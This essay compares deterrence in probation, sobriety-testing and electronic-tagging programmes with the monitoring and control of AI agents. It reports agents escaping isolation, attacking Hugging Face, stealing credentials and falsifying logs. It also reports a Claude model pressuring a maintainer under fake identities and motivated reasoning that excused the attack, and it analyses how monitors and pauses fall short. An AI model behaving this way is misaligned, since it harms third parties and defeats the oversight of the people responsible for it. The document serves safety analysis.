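The benefits shrank over time. *HOPE II* (Hawken, Kulick and colleagues, 2016) followed the trial's participants for 76 months. By then, 42% of the HOPE group and 47% of the others had faced a new charge, a difference that was not statistically significant. But courts had revoked probation (sent someone to prison for violating it) for 13% of the HOPE group, against 27% of the others.

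The follow-up also found that probationers thought punishment was more likely than it was, so HOPE's reputation apparently deterred them more than its actual enforcement would have. Tags could deter people through a similar misconception, at least until wearers break curfew a few times without being punished.

### Four counties try to repeat it

By 2015 programmes like HOPE had spread to 28 states. The federal government paid for a larger trial in one county each in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment*, randomly assigned 743 people to HOPE and 761 to ordinary probation.

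| Outcome | Hawaii, HOPE | Hawaii, ordinary | Four counties, HOPE | Four counties, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed probation appointments | 9% | 23% | 30% | 44% |
| New arrest | 21% | 47% | 40% | 44% |
| Probation revoked | 7% | 15% | 25% | 22% |

The two trials used different follow-up periods and may have counted missed appointments differently, so the differences between groups are more informative than the rates themselves. HOPE reduced missed appointments by 14 percentage points in both trials. It reduced arrests by 26 points in Hawaii but by only four in the other counties, where the difference was not statistically significant. With about 750 people in each group, the true effect on arrests there is probably between a nine-point reduction and a one-point increase, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with one as large as Hawaii's.

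HOPE probably also reduced drug use in the four counties. Officers recorded about 8 drug-related violations per 100 tests in the HOPE group, compared with 19 among ordinary probationers, although they may have tested ordinary probationers mainly when they suspected drug use. The researchers' own mouth-swab tests also found less drug use under HOPE, but only about a third of participants gave follow-up interviews.

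HOPE probationers spent an average of 47 days in jail, compared with 33 for the others, and cost about $14,700 each over two years, compared with $11,400. Some lost their jobs because they had to leave work for drug tests.

### Why the results differed

Alm (2016), in *HOPE Probation*, blames how the four counties applied his idea and argues that the evaluators tested a programme of sanctions alone. He says that in Honolulu, penalties supported a working relationship between probationers and trained officers, who also helped probationers to change.

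Lattimore and colleagues reply that the federal government's call for applicants described no such requirement. All four probation offices also had some mix of risk assessment and referral to treatment. Hawken, who had evaluated the Hawaii programme, led the team that trained the counties, so they were unlikely to have misunderstood it. The counties also followed the model closely, penalising between 91% and more than 99% of violations.

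Lattimore and colleagues put more weight on the conditions of ordinary probation. In two counties, courts revoked probation for only 9% and 13% of the comparison group, which left little to improve. Officers in one county could already order short jail stays themselves. People in both groups strongly expected that if they broke the rules, their probation officer would find out and have them arrested, so HOPE may have had less certainty to add.

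The penalty also has to matter to the person who faces it. Some probationers with long experience of jail told the researchers that a few more days there did not trouble them, and that they would return to crime when their probation ended. Most of those interviewed gave little thought to punishment before a violation, which is a problem for the expected-cost model. That model assumes that people weigh costs and benefits before they act (Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2016, *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment*).

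Another possible explanation is that the penalties mostly changed the behaviour that officials checked. A urine test detects drug use but not burglary, so testing prevents burglaries only if drug use was causing them. That link may have been stronger in Hawaii, where about two-thirds of HOPE participants abused methamphetamine. In the four counties, only 31% of participants were on probation for a drug offence. But this can't be the full explanation, because the share was 44% in the Oregon and Texas counties, and arrests did not fall significantly there either.

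Results from the Texas county hint that swiftness may matter, though the comparison covers only four counties, which differed in many other ways. The Texas county held 66% of violation hearings within three days, compared with 37% to 56% in the other three, and it was the only one where HOPE probationers went longer before a revocation.

A separate randomised trial in Delaware also found no benefit from a similar programme. O'Connell, Brent and Visher (2016) concluded in *Decide Your Time* that swift and certain supervision is not a "one-size-fits-all" strategy. That seems right, but it would be more useful to know in advance which offenders it helps.

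### Twice-daily breath tests in South Dakota

South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety programme requires people arrested for alcohol-related offences, often repeat drink-drivers, to stop drinking and prove it. Originally, they took a breath test every morning and evening. According to *SCRAM CAM Critical Component of Statewide 24/7 Sobriety Project*, a page from SCRAM Systems, which sells alcohol-monitoring equipment, staff walked anyone who failed across the hall to the county jail for a short stay. Missing a test meant a day or two in jail.

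Beau Kilmer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, led the main evaluation, published in 2013. The programme reached different counties at different times, so his team could compare arrests before and after it arrived. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of programme evaluations, the team used arrest data from 2001 to 2010. The team counted the programme as operating in a county once participants numbered at least a quarter of the county's average monthly drink-driving arrests.

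Repeat drink-driving arrests fell by 12% and domestic violence arrests by 9%, according to Juneau Empire's *States monitor alcohol offenders with twice-daily tests*. These figures cover whole counties, including people who never took a breath test, so the effect on participants was probably larger. Domestic violence arrests fell even though a breath test can't detect violence, so the monitored behaviour, drinking, seems to have been a cause of the unmonitored one.

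A later study followed individuals instead of counties. APPAM's *Criminal Deterrence*, a summary from an association of policy researchers, reports that repeat offenders in the programme were still less likely to be arrested 12 months later. Neither study assigned people at random, so other differences between counties or offenders could explain part of the results.

South Dakota News Watch's *South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety experiment could roll out nationwide* reports that the American Civil Liberties Union sued over the programme. The group's regional legal director argued that treatment works better than jailing people and causing them to lose their jobs.

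### Why false alerts weaken deterrence

HOPE in Hawaii and 24/7 Sobriety had accurate tests, rules that everyone knew, and officials who responded nearly every time. The four counties had largely the same conditions and still did not reduce arrests, so these conditions are not enough. But neither HOPE in Hawaii nor 24/7 Sobriety could probably have worked if the tests had often been wrong.

A penalty deters someone only to the extent that obeying the rule helps them avoid it. The expected-cost model above leaves this out, because it assumes that people who obey are never punished. A better version is

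deterrent effect = (chance of punishment after a violation − chance of punishment without one) × severity

The man from the earlier example, for whom a night out is worth two days in jail, would stay in if every alert from his tag brought five days. The tag raises an alert on 95% of the nights he goes out and 1% of the nights he stays in, so he would serve an average of 4.75 days for each night out and 0.05 for each night in.

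Now suppose the tag is faulty and raises an alert on 60% of the nights he stays in. He then serves an average of three days for each night at home, so going out adds only 1.75 days, which is less than the night out is worth to him. He goes out, even though the tag still detects 95% of violations and officials still punish every alert. Doubling the penalty would keep him at home, but he would then serve an average of six days for each night he stayed in.

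An error rate of 60% is far worse than anything in the tagging records, but much lower rates can do similar damage if a single alert is enough to send someone to prison for the rest of their sentence. With false alerts on 5% of nights, a man who obeys his curfew for a 30-night month still has a 79% chance of being sent to prison. If he goes out one night, the chance rises to 99%, so obeying lowers his risk by only 20 percentage points. Short penalties like HOPE's work better when there are false alerts, because someone who has just served a few days by mistake still has a reason to avoid the next few.

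People also don't know these probabilities and have to judge them from the penalties they see. In the earlier example of 100,000 daily sessions, violations were so rare that if a person were behind each session and every alert brought a penalty, over 99% of those punished would be innocent. A violator would still be 95 times as likely to be punished as anyone else. But people who discussed their penalties with each other would mostly hear from others who had done nothing wrong, and could reasonably conclude that punishment was random.

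Officials would soon stop punishing every alert, because false alerts take up the same hearings and jail places as real violations. If a court can hear 10 cases a week but receives 10 true alerts and 40 false ones, and can't tell them apart, a violator's chance of a penalty falls to 20%.

HOPE ran a second test when a probationer denied using drugs, which helped keep penalties tied to actual drug use. Unlike a urine sample, a lost tag signal can't be retested, so an agency that wanted to punish every curfew breach within days would need another way to check, such as phoning the wearer's home while the alert was still open.

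## Records of how AI agents are monitored

An AI company can usually reread what an agent did. The log contains the agent's commands and often its chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. If someone is monitoring the agent and has time to read the log, an alert about the agent should therefore be easier to check than an alert about an offender's lost tag signal, which a court can't retest.

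### What OpenAI monitors

After its own agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors them. Until then, it had mainly monitored the chains of thought of agents that wrote code for its staff, rather than those of research agents, such as those taking security tests. It has since extended this monitoring to the training and testing of its leading models, and aims to cover every agent that can use tools. The monitors check for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get round safeguards.

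The agents involved in the break-in were taking a security test, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to find out what the models could do without them. That is reasonable, since the test would otherwise partly measure the safeguards. But a monitor that only raised alerts would not have blocked anything, so OpenAI could have kept one running without distorting the result, provided the agents didn't react to it.

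OpenAI now aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes when a monitor flags something. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI does not give the number of alerts, the share that are false or the number of people who review them. Without these figures, readers cannot tell whether staff can keep to the 30-minute limit. Suppose a test runs 30,000 agents and the monitor wrongly pages someone about 0.1% of them. Staff would get 30 false pages, which would take 15 hours of work if each took the full half hour. If the pages arrived together, staff would miss the limit on most of them and have to pause harmless work.

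### The July 2026 incident

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) established the scale of the incident. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. On 8 July, OpenAI began experiments with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents gained administrator-level access to some of its systems and copied private code.

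OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice that something was wrong.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, a team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes none |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity | Staff traced it to a security test and advised that the test need not stop |
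| 5 July | Monitoring systems raised an alert after heavy agent activity had caused an outage | Staff took the affected service offline that day, fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Staff investigated and found the message board, but the on-call responders saw no need to stop the test. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but it says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' communication at the time. In Chicago, people also looked at Lawrence Reed's alerts and took no further action, so a more sensitive monitor would not have helped in either case.

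The response on 5 July was much faster, perhaps because a broken service is hard to ignore. But staff dealt mainly with the weaknesses that the agents had used, and the agents found others and were back on the internet on 8 July, a day after testing resumed. An English court takes a similar risk when it bails a man again on the conditions he has just broken.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI discovered its connection to the break-in on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, when it found that its agents had held credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

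OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company made this judgement after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for. The June alert had also given staff far more than a day's warning, and the test continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it. The new rule on pausing may therefore matter more than the earlier page, because staff who receive a severe alert now need a reason to let the activity continue.

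### How long it took to stop the agents

The alert on 19 July arrived at 12:03 UTC, just after 5am on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems.

| Time after the alert | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | Latest time for a pause under OpenAI's new targets, had they applied |
| 2 hours 40 minutes | Agents had stolen credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets |
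| 3 hours 56 minutes | Agents took full control of an underlying server |
| 4 hours 45 minutes | An agent created an administrator account |
| 5 hours 31 minutes | Agents solved the test problem |
| 5 hours 34 minutes | Staff began stopping the tests |

The 956 secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, whereas a tag wearer who breaks curfew doesn't usually obtain credentials for the monitoring centre's systems.

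Under the new targets, a pause would have come before all the later events in the table. But even an hour can be too long. During the Hugging Face attack, agents obtained credentials from one of the company's servers and shared them with other agents 26 minutes later. A pause after an hour would have been too late to prevent this, and somebody would still have had to replace the credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's alerts now page a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

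Stopping the runs on 19 July also did not stop the model everywhere. OpenAI had blocked new runs of the test by 20 July, and it reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible. On 29 July it shut down another version from that family that it had missed. A company with an up-to-date list of all its running agents could have found that version sooner.

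OpenAI is building tools that would halt every run of a given type at once. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if the person paged doesn't answer, whereas in tagging an unanswered alert leaves the wearer free to stay out. Going by the dates OpenAI gives, all three of its alerts arrived at weekends, when an automatic stop would be especially useful.

### How fast agents work

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the best public models succeed about half the time on new, harder tasks that would take a person 27 hours. This figure does not measure how long the agent works.

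METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR doesn't publish exact times, because they depend on the provider and the set-up. If an agent worked five times as fast as a person, it would finish a task that takes a person 27 hours in about five hours and 24 minutes. OpenAI took slightly longer than that to begin stopping its agents on 19 July. Serco takes an average of 20 hours to send a breach pack, much longer than the agent would need to finish the task.

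The 27-hour figure is also imprecise. METR (2026) estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. Despite this uncertainty, an agent can do more than a day of human work in an afternoon, so a reviewer who reads the log the next morning will find out what happened too late to stop it.

An agent's speed also increases the amount a reviewer has to read. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions in the attack on its systems between 9 and 13 July, or two to three a minute, day and night. At one minute per action, a person would need more than seven working weeks to read them all. METR notes that agents are faster than people partly because they take fewer actions, for instance by writing a program in one go. In ordinary work, a reviewer may therefore see fewer steps than a human programmer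 would leave, but more could depend on each one.

Most of the 17,600 actions failed, which should have made the attack easier to detect. A monitor that flagged only one in a thousand would still raise about 17 alerts. That is an optimistic estimate, because a monitor that missed one action might miss similar ones for the same reason. But a persistent attacker gives a monitor many chances to detect it. The difficult part in July was getting someone to act on what the monitor found.

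### People who approve an agent's requests

Some companies try to have an agent's actions reviewed before it takes them. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has a mode in which a second model reviews any step that needs extra permission and blocks risky steps or asks the user to confirm them.

A confirmation is useful only if the user considers the request. OpenAI's account of the incident does not include how often users approve requests. The alarm experiments give some reason for concern, because most students responded to about the same share of alarms as they expected to be true. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a user who behaved like those students would approve nearly every request.

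A high approval rate would not prove that users were careless. In this example, a user who reads every request and refuses only the harmful ones approves 99.9%, while a user who clicks "yes" without reading approves 100%. Staged harmful requests would distinguish the two users, just as staged violations can test the people who review alerts.

### When the reviewers are AI models

People can't read 70,000 messages quickly either. At 30 seconds each, that would take over 580 hours. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which is 144 hours of work for three people on eight-hour days. They also had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to study. They therefore left much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". The whole investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing.

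The arrangement let three people investigate an incident that would otherwise have needed a large team, but it also introduced errors. For example, the software that sorted the messages was particularly bad at distinguishing attempts to deceive the test's scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so the investigators had to combine the two categories.

A reviewer also needs an accurate log. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors and automatic graders ultimately receive. The two accounts may refer to different records. Either way, a company needs a record that the agent can't change, for the same reason that a court wants a tag that reports when its strap is cut.

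In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran the reviewing model from Codex on records of the July attack. The model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested. This is encouraging, but the attack was already known, and OpenAI does not say how many harmless actions the model would have flagged in ordinary work.

A second AI reviewer may also repeat the first one's errors. Two copies of a model have the same training, so if one accepts a bad excuse, the other probably will too. In the July incident, hundreds of agents joined an attack that they recognised was outside their assigned tasks. A company would be unwise to rely on another copy of the same model as its only reviewer.

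### Teams in which nobody checks

A team of agents may also check its own work less than a single agent would. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep costs low. No solution could do both, so the researchers could see which goal the agents sacrificed.

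With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software missed about 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis cases in the final test, a gap of 59 percentage points. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was only one point. On a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

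Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, or to fix a harmful result when they found one. Averaged over the models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for a single agent than for a team. The difference fell to four points after the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it. The same behaviour explained much less of the gap on the news task.

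Three remedies familiar from tagging did not reliably help on the sepsis task: having a reviewer approve each programmer's work, making every programmer personally responsible for safety, and requiring programmers to escalate concerns to the manager. Since every team used copies of one model, the reviewers may have shared the programmers' blind spots, but the experiment can't separate the effect of shared blind spots from that of diffusion of responsibility.

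Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better than escalation. The lead was responsible for the whole system and could change any file, whoever had written it. This was most reliable when the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. Together, the two measures raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 32 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. Under escalation, the manager learned of a problem only if a programmer noticed and reported it, whereas the lead had to look for problems and could fix them.

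These experiments are only indirect evidence about teams of AI monitors, because the agents were all Claude models and were building software rather than watching other agents for misconduct. But the results fit what happened at OpenAI, where different people saw parts of the problem in May, June and early July. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must respond to misbehaving models and who may pause or end the models' work. In England, the National Audit Office found that nobody had that kind of responsibility for the whole tagging system.

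### What a company can do that a court cannot

Unlike an offender's electronic tag, a monitor can block an agent's next step, so people need to respond quickly only to the harmful steps it misses.

Stopping an AI agent by mistake also does much less damage than jailing a person by mistake. Michael Matthews spent time in a Chicago jail over alerts that his lawyer says were wrong. A researcher whose experiment pauses for an hour loses some work and computing time but can usually restart it.

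Pausing an agent can do more harm when other people depend on its work. If it is halfway through moving a hospital's appointment records, a sudden stop could leave some patients without an appointment. The company would need to decide in advance which jobs it can interrupt at any time and which it can interrupt only at a safe point. Staff may also resist pauses that delay their own projects, so the person who decides whether to pause an agent should not be someone waiting for its results.

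Agents' violations can also be more clustered than wearers'. Wearers mostly break curfew for their own reasons, and arresting one doesn't stop the others. The agents in July were copies of a few models in similar situations, and hundreds of them misbehaved within days. An average base rate would be a poor guide to staffing for this, because reviewers might see no real violations for months and then hundreds at once. But after confirming a single serious alert, the company could pause every agent on the same test without first investigating each one.

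## Whether deterrence applies to AI agents

A company can simply pause an agent, but a threat to pause it works only if the agent takes the threat into account. Fear of a penalty may explain part of the fall in offending among tag wearers. For a threat to deter an AI agent, five conditions have to hold:

1. The agent knows that a rule forbids the act.
2. It expects someone to detect a violation.
3. It expects a consequence to follow.
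4. It cares about that consequence.
5. The agent that makes the decision is also the one that bears the consequence.

For the fourth condition, an agent cares about a consequence if the prospect of it changes what the agent does, whether or not the agent has feelings.

If the five conditions were independent and each held 80% of the time, all five would hold at once only about 33% of the time. A tag wearer usually meets at least the first and the last, since he knows his curfew and is the one who would go to jail for breaking it, but all five are in doubt for an AI agent.

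### What would count as a penalty

The second condition is probably the easiest to arrange. A company can state in an agent's instructions, which stay available to the agent throughout the task, that a monitor reads every command. But the model also has to treat that statement as true. If a company exaggerates its monitoring, accounts of the real monitoring may end up in the next model's training data, which could make that model less likely to treat such statements as true.

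It is harder to find a consequence that an agent would care about.

| Penalty | What the agent could lose | Why it might not matter to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the task | The chance to finish the work | It may have no permitted way to finish anyway |
| Withdrawing access | Tools for later tasks | It may have no stake in later tasks |
| Retraining | Its present way of behaving, in later versions | The task is over before retraining starts |
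| Permanent shutdown | All further use of the model | It may be indifferent to whether the model continues |

All four can also protect people however little the agent cares about them.

Retraining is an unusual punishment because it changes a model's tendencies directly, whereas a fine makes burglary less worthwhile without changing what the burglar wants. Retraining can therefore work even on a model that did not anticipate it. This does not settle whether the prospect of retraining would restrain a model beforehand.

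Ending the task looks the most promising, because developers train agents to complete tasks. Suppose an agent would succeed 60% of the time by breaking a rule, unless a monitor caught it first and ended the task. Let d be the chance of being caught in time and q the chance of success by permitted means. An agent that cared only about finishing would break the rule if

0.6 × (1 − d) > q

If q is 40%, the agent breaks the rule only when d is below a third. If the agent is stuck, q is zero and it has nothing to lose, so it breaks the rule unless the monitor is certain to catch it. The threat is therefore weakest when the agent has run out of permitted options, which is also when it has the most reason to look for forbidden ones.

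### Memory and copies

Criminologists distinguish specific deterrence, which discourages the punished person from offending again, from general deterrence, which discourages other people. An agent that starts each task with no record of the last one can't learn from its own punishment. The company running the agent could describe the punishment in the next agent's instructions, but that would be general deterrence, because that agent would be learning from another's punishment.

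An agent has something like a memory within a long task. Its model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when the log of its work grows too long, the model writes a summary and continues from that. A warning given early in the task can remain available to the agent for days if the summary includes it.

The fifth condition is harder to apply when a model runs as many copies. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model on one project and shuts down any copy that breaks a rule. Shutdown is a full penalty for a copy whose goal is to keep its own session running, but hardly a penalty for one whose only goal is the project's success, because the project loses only a thousandth of its workforce.

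Pausing all 1,000 copies after one violation would give a copy that cares about the project more to lose by committing one, and it may be a sensible precaution anyway. But it would also give every copy a reason not to report another's violation.

Retraining raises the same problem, because the session in which the model broke the rule has ended and the penalty applies to a later version. A model might act to protect its successors from changes, or the prospect of those changes might not affect its behavior.

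### Penalty, habit or suspected test

An agent may obey a rule while monitored because it is weighing a penalty, because training gave it a habit of obeying, or because it suspects it is being tested. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by changing one thing at a time.

| What researchers change | If the agent weighs a penalty | If it has a trained habit | If it suspects a test |
|---|---|---|---|
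| They state a harsher penalty | Fewer violations | No change | Little change, unless the threat itself looks like part of a test |
| They state that nobody will check the log | More violations | No change | Possibly no change, since a test could include that statement |
| They make the task look more like ordinary work | No change, if the agent expects the same monitoring | No change, if the habit extends to ordinary work | More violations |

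Suspecting a test can also deter an agent by raising the chance of detection it expects. Suppose an agent expects a test to detect every violation and ordinary monitoring to detect 20%. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that it is being tested, it expects a 92% chance of detection. In ordinary work, it might put the chance of a test at 5% and expect only a 24% chance of detection. A penalty that deterred the agent during the test could therefore fail in ordinary work, even though the company had seen it obey throughout the test.

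A trained habit, if reliable, is more useful than either of the others because it doesn't depend on whether anyone is watching. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, aims for this in its published principles, where it asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing or observing it (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). If training fully achieved that, adding threats would not improve Claude's behavior.

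### The attack on a software maintainer

The best evidence on how agents respond to information about consequences comes from an accident during a test in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic uses for its general-release models were off.

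Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the task instructions had mistakenly prohibited the intended route. Mythos 5 tried permitted approaches first and failed. In the most serious run, it then submitted malicious code to a software project unconnected to the test and used fake identities to press the developers to accept it. A human maintainer refused the code. The model kept pressing the maintainers until it reached its text limit, which ended the run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations.

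AISI did not report any real-world harm, but it wanted to know why Mythos 5 had attacked people. The model had called them "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces the follow-up, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

The researchers took the summary that Mythos 5 was working from just before it submitted the malicious code and applied up to 16 edits. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet. From each version, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools, so nothing it did could affect anyone. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

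With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its conduct did not change. Even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 replays, which is compatible with a true continuation rate above about 86%.

The first condition therefore needs a stricter reading. Mythos 5 could state the rule when asked but didn't apply it while it worked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and conduct was clear in just three models.

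An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the drop from 25 is far too large to be chance. The section stated the rule, named the people it covered and instructed the model to undo what it had already done to them, but threatened no penalty. A company considering threats should first check whether it has written the rule down.

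### Reasoning that excuses the act

Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was simulated, and its arguments were poor. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers routinely use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured whatever conclusions let the model finish its task, though they couldn't check this without access to the training process.

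If this is right, it is a serious problem for deterrence, because an agent that concludes the rule doesn't apply has no reason to weigh the penalty, however severe. A drink-driver who has decided he is sober is in a similar position, but a breath test can correct him, whereas Mythos 5 already had the correct information.

The same reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues say that in a separate incident, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's notes made its conduct look justified. Bot Mutiny reports Anthropic's view that the safeguards on its released model Fable 5 would have immediately flagged the behaviour in the AISI incident. These statements are about different monitors and incidents, so both may be true.

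### Earlier information had more effect

Anthropic replayed the most serious run from several points, also without real internet access. These are its results as Bot Mutiny reports them.

| Start of the replay | What Anthropic measured | Original record | Edited record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Mythos 5 began the attack | 83% | 13% |
| Middle or late in the attack | Mythos 5 stopped on its own | 2% | 5% |

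The early edit changed the model's own earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. The later edits made it clear that the model was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that the model builds up "momentum". This would also explain why AISI's edits failed, since AISI's replays began when the attack was well under way. But the early edit also differed in content, and a model may give more weight to a thought that appears to be its own.

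AISI's other results fit the idea of momentum. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued the attack when the replay put them in the middle of it. In a separate set of 100 scenarios, where they would have had to start an attack themselves, they tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs or fewer. The replays also gave them Mythos 5's summary to work from, so they may partly have been following another model's lead.

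If threats work like information about harm, a company should state them before the agent starts work, because a warning after the first alert would come too late to have much effect. Nobody has tested this on threats. As AISI and Anthropic describe them, the edits were about who the target was and who might get hurt. One of AISI's edits mentioned "real-world consequences", but it meant consequences for the people under attack, not for the model.

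The failure of the later edits therefore doesn't show that penalties would fail. A burglar unmoved by his victim's distress may still fear prison. The fall from 83% to 13% seems to reflect a trained reluctance to harm people, which took effect once the possibility of harm appeared in the model's reasoning. It isn't evidence that deterrence works, because the edit didn't threaten any penalty.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could keep the scenario fixed and randomly vary what they tell the agent in its instructions about who reads the log, what happens after a violation and how soon it happens. AISI's investigation included 2,250 replays across ten models, while the main trial of swift penalties in Hawaii had 493 people.

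### Newer models and suspected tests

Each of the 100 scenarios put a model in a simulated hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed. The researchers measured how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and read its chain of thought to find out why it held back in the other runs. The Opus and Mythos models are Anthropic's, and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

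| Model | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

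Fear of a penalty is not among the main reasons. It could be counted under "practical barriers", if a model expected someone to notice the attack and block it, or it could have influenced a model without appearing in the chain of thought. But the simplest reading is that some models held back because they treated the act as wrong or forbidden, and others because they couldn't carry it out. Incapacitation worked on the second group, but that success is fragile. GPT-5.5 has the same score as Opus 5.5, but it might attack more often if attacking were easier.

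Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better than Mythos 5 and far more often raised the possibility that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs, although it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better detection of tests.

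If Opus 5 differed from Mythos 5 only in never attacking when it suspected a test, it would have to suspect a test in about 98% of runs to bring the attack rate from 60% down to 1%. If it suspected one less often, some other change must explain part of the drop. Researchers could check this by looking only at runs in which a model never mentioned a test, though a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

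Anthropic examines a model's internal activity to try to detect when it suspects a test but doesn't write this down. In Anthropic's audits, awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

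Suspecting a test could make a model behave better or worse. A model that suspects someone is judging its conduct has a reason to behave, but one that suspects its surroundings are simulated may lose a reason to behave because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, and it still attempted delivery in 32%.

The agent was right that it was in a simulation, so it might have behaved better on a real network. But agents also mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that models appeared to think they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal work, which was real. At that rate, the invented company with 100,000 sessions a day would have 760 in which an agent might discount the consequences of its actions.

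Even if a model has benign motives for behaving well when it suspects a test, the test may not show a company how it behaves otherwise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better than earlier models at recognising tests, and Anthropic's researchers concluded that it wasn't being malicious in behaving well when it suspected it was being observed, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. People also behave best when they think someone is watching. In another study, UK AISI found that, when asked, every model it tested could reliably tell AISI's scenarios from records of ordinary use.

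### Could a company make deterrence work?

The argument for trying deterrence is that models reason about consequences. In AISI's replays, models explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. Anthropic also describes an agent that published a hostile article about a software maintainer who had rejected its code, to coerce him into changing his mind. An agent that tries to change a person's decision by punishing them for it can presumably understand a threat directed at itself.

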